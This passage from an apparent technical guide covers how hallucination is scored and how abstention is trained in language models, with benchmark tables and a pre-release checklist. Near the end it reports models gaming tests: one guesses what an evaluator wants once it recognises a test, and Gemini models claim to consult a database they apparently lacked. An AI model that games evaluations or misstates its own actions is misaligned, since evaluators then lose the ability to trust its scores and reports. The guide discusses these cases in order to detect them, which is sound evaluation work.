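For facts in the first two rows, the trainer has to add the answer to the training data. If retrieved documents contain the answer, the trainer can use them to write the varied statements described earlier.

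Self-checking is a poor way to select training data about recently updated facts, even when the model produces the new answer, because in the multi-verse state any old answers among the samples would also pass the filter.

Before running the loop on a large dataset, a trainer can test it on a few hundred labelled facts. The most useful measurement is how often the model accepts its own right and wrong answers to the *same* question. If it accepts both about equally often, filtering will change little, and if it accepts the wrong ones more often, the loop will do harm. If the model accepts almost everything but still scores right answers higher, raising the acceptance threshold may help.

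The pilot should compare the model's own filter with an external check and with unfiltered self-training, using the same number of training examples for each. Unfiltered self-training is included because it improved generation more than filtering with the model's own checks did on Li and colleagues' trivia questions. Training the model only on answers, not on its verdicts, avoids directly teaching it to say "Yes" to its own mistakes. After every round, the trainer should still measure how often the model rejects wrong answers collected before training began, and stop if that rate falls.

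## Choose scoring rules that do not reward guessing

Trainers use test scores to choose between datasets, settings and checkpoints, so a scoring rule affects a model even if nobody trains on the test. Most factual tests report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can raise the score but cannot lower it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring rules that reward guessing are one reason models keep making things up. They checked ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

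The follow-up article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), expands the argument and compares two small OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the score when each wrong answer subtracts one point.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
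| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. So o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often, not from knowing more.

### When an answer is worth giving

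A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold.

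- **With *t* = 0.5,** a wrong answer costs 1 point. A model that is 60% confident expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and should answer.
- **With *t* = 0.75,** a wrong answer costs 3 points. The same model expects 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points and should decline. At 80% confidence it expects 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points and should answer.

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula and the 2026 article both give 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

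The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A trivia assistant might use 0.5, and an assistant that gives drug doses might use 0.9, at which a wrong answer loses 9 points.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

Evaluators have usually applied penalties after the model has answered, so the model can't take them into account. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the question. They tested whether this would encourage a developer to adopt a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't.

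The table shows average scores on SimpleQA without and with the check. Under the closed rubric, the model did not know the rule.

| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
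| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy (the first column of scores) but raised it in all the other columns. These include the column with a hidden penalty, so a penalty is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the rule has a separate benefit, because the models could then decline more often without the check. Stating it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check.

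For the open rubric with no penalty, the researchers used a different check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined to answer.

The models were still overconfident. Without the check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### How errors in generation relate to errors in judgement

Scoring can explain why models go on guessing after post-training, but Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining produces false statements in the first place. They prove a bound that connects generation errors to errors in judging whether a statement is valid:

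$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta$$

The terms are:

- **err** is the share of the model's responses that are wrong.
- **err<sub>iiv</sub>** is the error rate on an "is it valid?" test, in which half of the responses are valid training examples and half are random errors.
- **$\mathcal{V}_c$ and $\mathcal{E}_c$** are the valid and wrong responses to prompt *c*. The ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
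- **δ** measures miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model and the training data give to the responses that the model considers likely.

This test counts a response as "valid" if the model's probability of generating it is above $1/\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|$, without asking the model to judge the response.

For example, suppose a person's birthday is absent from the training data, and a model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, which is below the cutoff, so the test labels every date invalid. This is correct for all but the true date, which makes err<sub>iiv</sub> one half. There are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and δ is zero if the training data always gives a date for such questions. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error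 rate is 99.7%.

The proof assumes error-free training data. Real data contains errors, so real error rates may be higher. The bound is weak for a model with a large δ, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, but post-training can make it larger, so the bound doesn't mean that a finished model has to hallucinate. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise declined would never hallucinate.

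For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a related bound depends on exposure. If a fraction *s* of the *N* training examples state a fact that appears only once, and every question has at least *m* wrong answers, then with 99% probability

$$\text{err} + \delta \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If 20% of 100 million examples are birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated model gets at least 18% wrong. With a million examples, that minimum falls to about 8% because the third term is larger. This supports the earlier advice to repeat the facts that users need.

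However, neither bound predicts the generation-verification gap, because the "is it valid?" test uses generation probabilities. A model may judge an answer more accurately when someone asks it directly, as in the Volvo B58 example.

### Objections to the argument

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact or because its training discouraged it from declining to answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them in an experiment. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer.

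Requiring GPT-5-mini to guess raised the share of questions it answered by about 62 percentage points, but raised the share it answered correctly by only 6 points. About one in ten of the extra answers was therefore right. The model seems to have been unable to produce most of the facts under either rule, so the rule mainly determined whether it abstained or answered incorrectly.

Another objection is that true statements can count as hallucinations. An earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines facts as statements that belong to the distribution the training documents come from. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it said something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The objection applies less to the 2025 paper, because that paper defines valid and wrong responses separately and assumes only that the training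 data is valid.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Their three categories leave out hedged answers such as "probably 1987". Their experiment shows which version of a model each score would favour, but it doesn't test whether models developed under a different score would hallucinate less. The arithmetic shows that scoring can reward guessing, but how much this incentive contributes to hallucination is unknown.

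### What current factual tests score

The table compares four current tests. In all of them the model writes an answer, and none measures how often the model accepts correct candidate answers and rejects wrong ones.

| Test | What the model does | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | Answers 1,000 short questions from memory | F1, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones |
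| AA-Omniscience | Answers 6,000 questions on 42 topics without search | Points for correct answers, a penalty for wrong ones, nothing for declining |
| FACTS | Answers from memory, with search, from images and from supplied documents | Average accuracy over the four parts |
| HalluHard | Holds 950 three-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and programming | Hallucination rate, with and without web search |

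F1 is a compromise. If a model attempts a share *a* of the questions and gets a share *c* of all questions right, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

and one more answer raises the score if its chance of being right is above half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.5 therefore gains by guessing whenever it is more than 25% confident. On the SimpleQA figures above, F1 would rank GPT-5-mini (0.23) ahead of o4-mini (0.21), the reverse of their order by accuracy.

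AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread as the share of all questions answered wrong. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%.

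Other models have had lower rates. Grok 4.20 set a record of 22% in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported 4.2% for an unreleased Google model on version 1.1 of the benchmark, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. If the rate is still defined the same way, that model was wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions. The March result may come from an earlier version, so it is unclear how much rates have improved since then.

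A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The 45% condition rules out such a model, and a trainer comparing checkpoints needs a similar condition.

HalluHard is harder because a long answer contains many claims. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the model's share of nonexistent references from 38.6% to 7%, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported. HalluHard therefore also tests how well a model uses what it finds, which is less relevant to measuring what the model has stored.

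Another set of tests from Artificial Analysis, the Decision Index, comes closer to measuring verification. It includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline, and a test of whether a model's decision stays consistent when the evaluator negates the question. But choosing among options is easier than judging a single candidate answer, so trainers still need their own tests of whether a model accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones.

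### Models that decline only open questions

Commercial models differ in when they decline to answer. Davidson and colleagues found that the GPT 5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined more often when the open questions were harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined lottery questions most, then basketball, then stock index values, in line with its accuracy on each. The two smaller Gemini models never declined an open question. On lottery draws before 2010, they gave wrong numbers where Gemini 3.1 Pro declined.

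No model declined a verification query, perhaps partly because of the prompt format. In the experiment with invented facts, the verification prompt told models to reply "True" or "False", which did not allow for "I don't know". The Gemini models often claimed to "check" a database before answering, although the researchers believe these models had no access to web search.

This difference affects the measured gap. Suppose a model can produce 30 of 100 facts, can recognise but not produce another 10, and can do neither for the remaining 60. When asked open questions, it gives wrong answers about the 10 and declines to answer about the 60.

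| Scoring | Generation (%) | Verification (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May decline open questions only | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| May decline in both | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| May decline in both, scored on attempted questions only | 75 | 100 | 25 |

In the first row, half of the 60 forced verdicts are right by luck. With the same option in both modes, the guesses disappear and the gap is 10 points, as it is after correcting for guessing. The last row is misleading because it scores the two abilities on different facts.

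A model may also decline questions it could have answered correctly. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by almost 6 points when it had to guess, so a test that let it decline open questions but not verification questions would have overstated its gap by that much. The safest approach is to run both the generation and verification tests twice, once with the option to decline and once without.

One of the two verdicts on a yes-or-no question always has a probability of at least 50%, so a model never gains by declining when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point. A threshold of 0.75 gives it a reason to decline in both modes.

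### Rewarding abstention in training

The same three scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the method described earlier, training makes responses more likely if they score above their group's average. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question, of which two are correct, two decline to answer and four are wrong. The table shows each response's reward minus the group's average, before scaling.

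| Reward for correct / declined / wrong | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 / 0 / −3 | +2.25 | +1.25 | −1.75 |

If the reward is accuracy alone, training discourages declining as much as it discourages wrong answers. If the reward includes a penalty for wrong answers, training encourages declining when the share of attempted answers that are correct is below the threshold, as it is here (two out of six). If five answers were correct, two declined and one was wrong, the last rule would give declining a weight of −0.25, because the model is right often enough to answer. As with correct answers, training can reinforce declining only if the model already does it at least occasionally.

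A heavy penalty for wrong answers can interfere with improving recall. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 16 attempts, declines five times and answers wrongly ten times. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the five declines together get about three times the weight of the one correct answer, so the model may learn to decline before it learns to recall. It therefore seems better to train recall first with little or no penalty and raise the penalty afterwards, though this order is an inference from the arithmetic.

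Recent methods address related problems:

- **One fixed threshold.** *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that most earlier rewards build in one attitude to risk. An earlier attempt to put the threshold in the prompt failed to teach a model to behave differently at different thresholds. The new method trains the model to follow the stated threshold directly.
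- **Declining too often.** The model in *CalibraRL* (2026), which answers from retrieved documents, sometimes declined questions that it answered correctly in other samples. The method adjusts the reward for declining to how well the model does on each question. It also penalises confident errors, since many of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.
- **Answers with several claims.** *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to single claims, so a model can flag one doubtful detail without withholding the whole answer.
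- **No retraining.** *I-CALM* (2026) encourages abstention while leaving the model unchanged, partly by adding short statements about truthfulness and humility.

These methods concern the answers a model gives, so we can only infer their effect on the gap. If a model learns to decline open questions but still judges every candidate answer, its measured gap will probably widen even though its knowledge hasn't changed. A trainer who rewards abstention should do so on verification queries too, with a confidence threshold above one half.

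### When the model recognises a test

If a model treats a question as a possible test, it may answer by guessing what the evaluator wants. Davidson and colleagues observed this in Gemini 3.1 Pro on lottery queries it had difficulty verifying. In one response, it accepted the numbers because it reasoned that statements in such prompts usually come from a real dataset. In another, it rejected them because it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably made up to test for hallucination.

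Neither verdict is evidence of what the model remembers. In a balanced test, a model that always makes the same assumption gains nothing overall, but the assumption can change the affirmation bias. A model that detects how evaluators make wrong candidates, however, could raise its overall score.

Adding some newly invented facts to the test would help detect this. No model can know them, so any difference in how often a model accepts the "correct" and "wrong" versions must come from clues in the candidates. The evaluator can also search the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, and ask some questions in the style of ordinary users. Stating a scoring rule makes it obvious that the question is part of a test, which is another reason to run a version without the rule.

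### Numbers to report before a release

For each number, the report should give the previous model's figure on the same questions, the reasoning effort, and whether the model could search.

| Report | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Open questions: correct, wrong and declined | Guessing that accuracy hides |
| The same, with an instruction to always guess | Facts that the model can produce but withholds |
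| Correct candidates: accepted, rejected and declined | Loss of recognition |
| Wrong candidates: accepted, rejected and declined, with their source and share of the test | Affirmation bias and candidates that are too easy |
| Gap with forced answers, before and after correction for guessing | A gap that comes from lucky verdicts |
| Gap with the option to decline in both modes | A gap that comes from different refusal habits |
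| Scores at stated thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 | Overconfidence, if a score is below zero |
| Rejection of superseded answers | The multi-verse state |
| All three rates for new facts, older facts and facts held out of question training | Forgetting, and practice that doesn't carry over |
| Acceptance of invented facts, and how often the reasoning mentions a test | Verdicts based on clues instead of memory |
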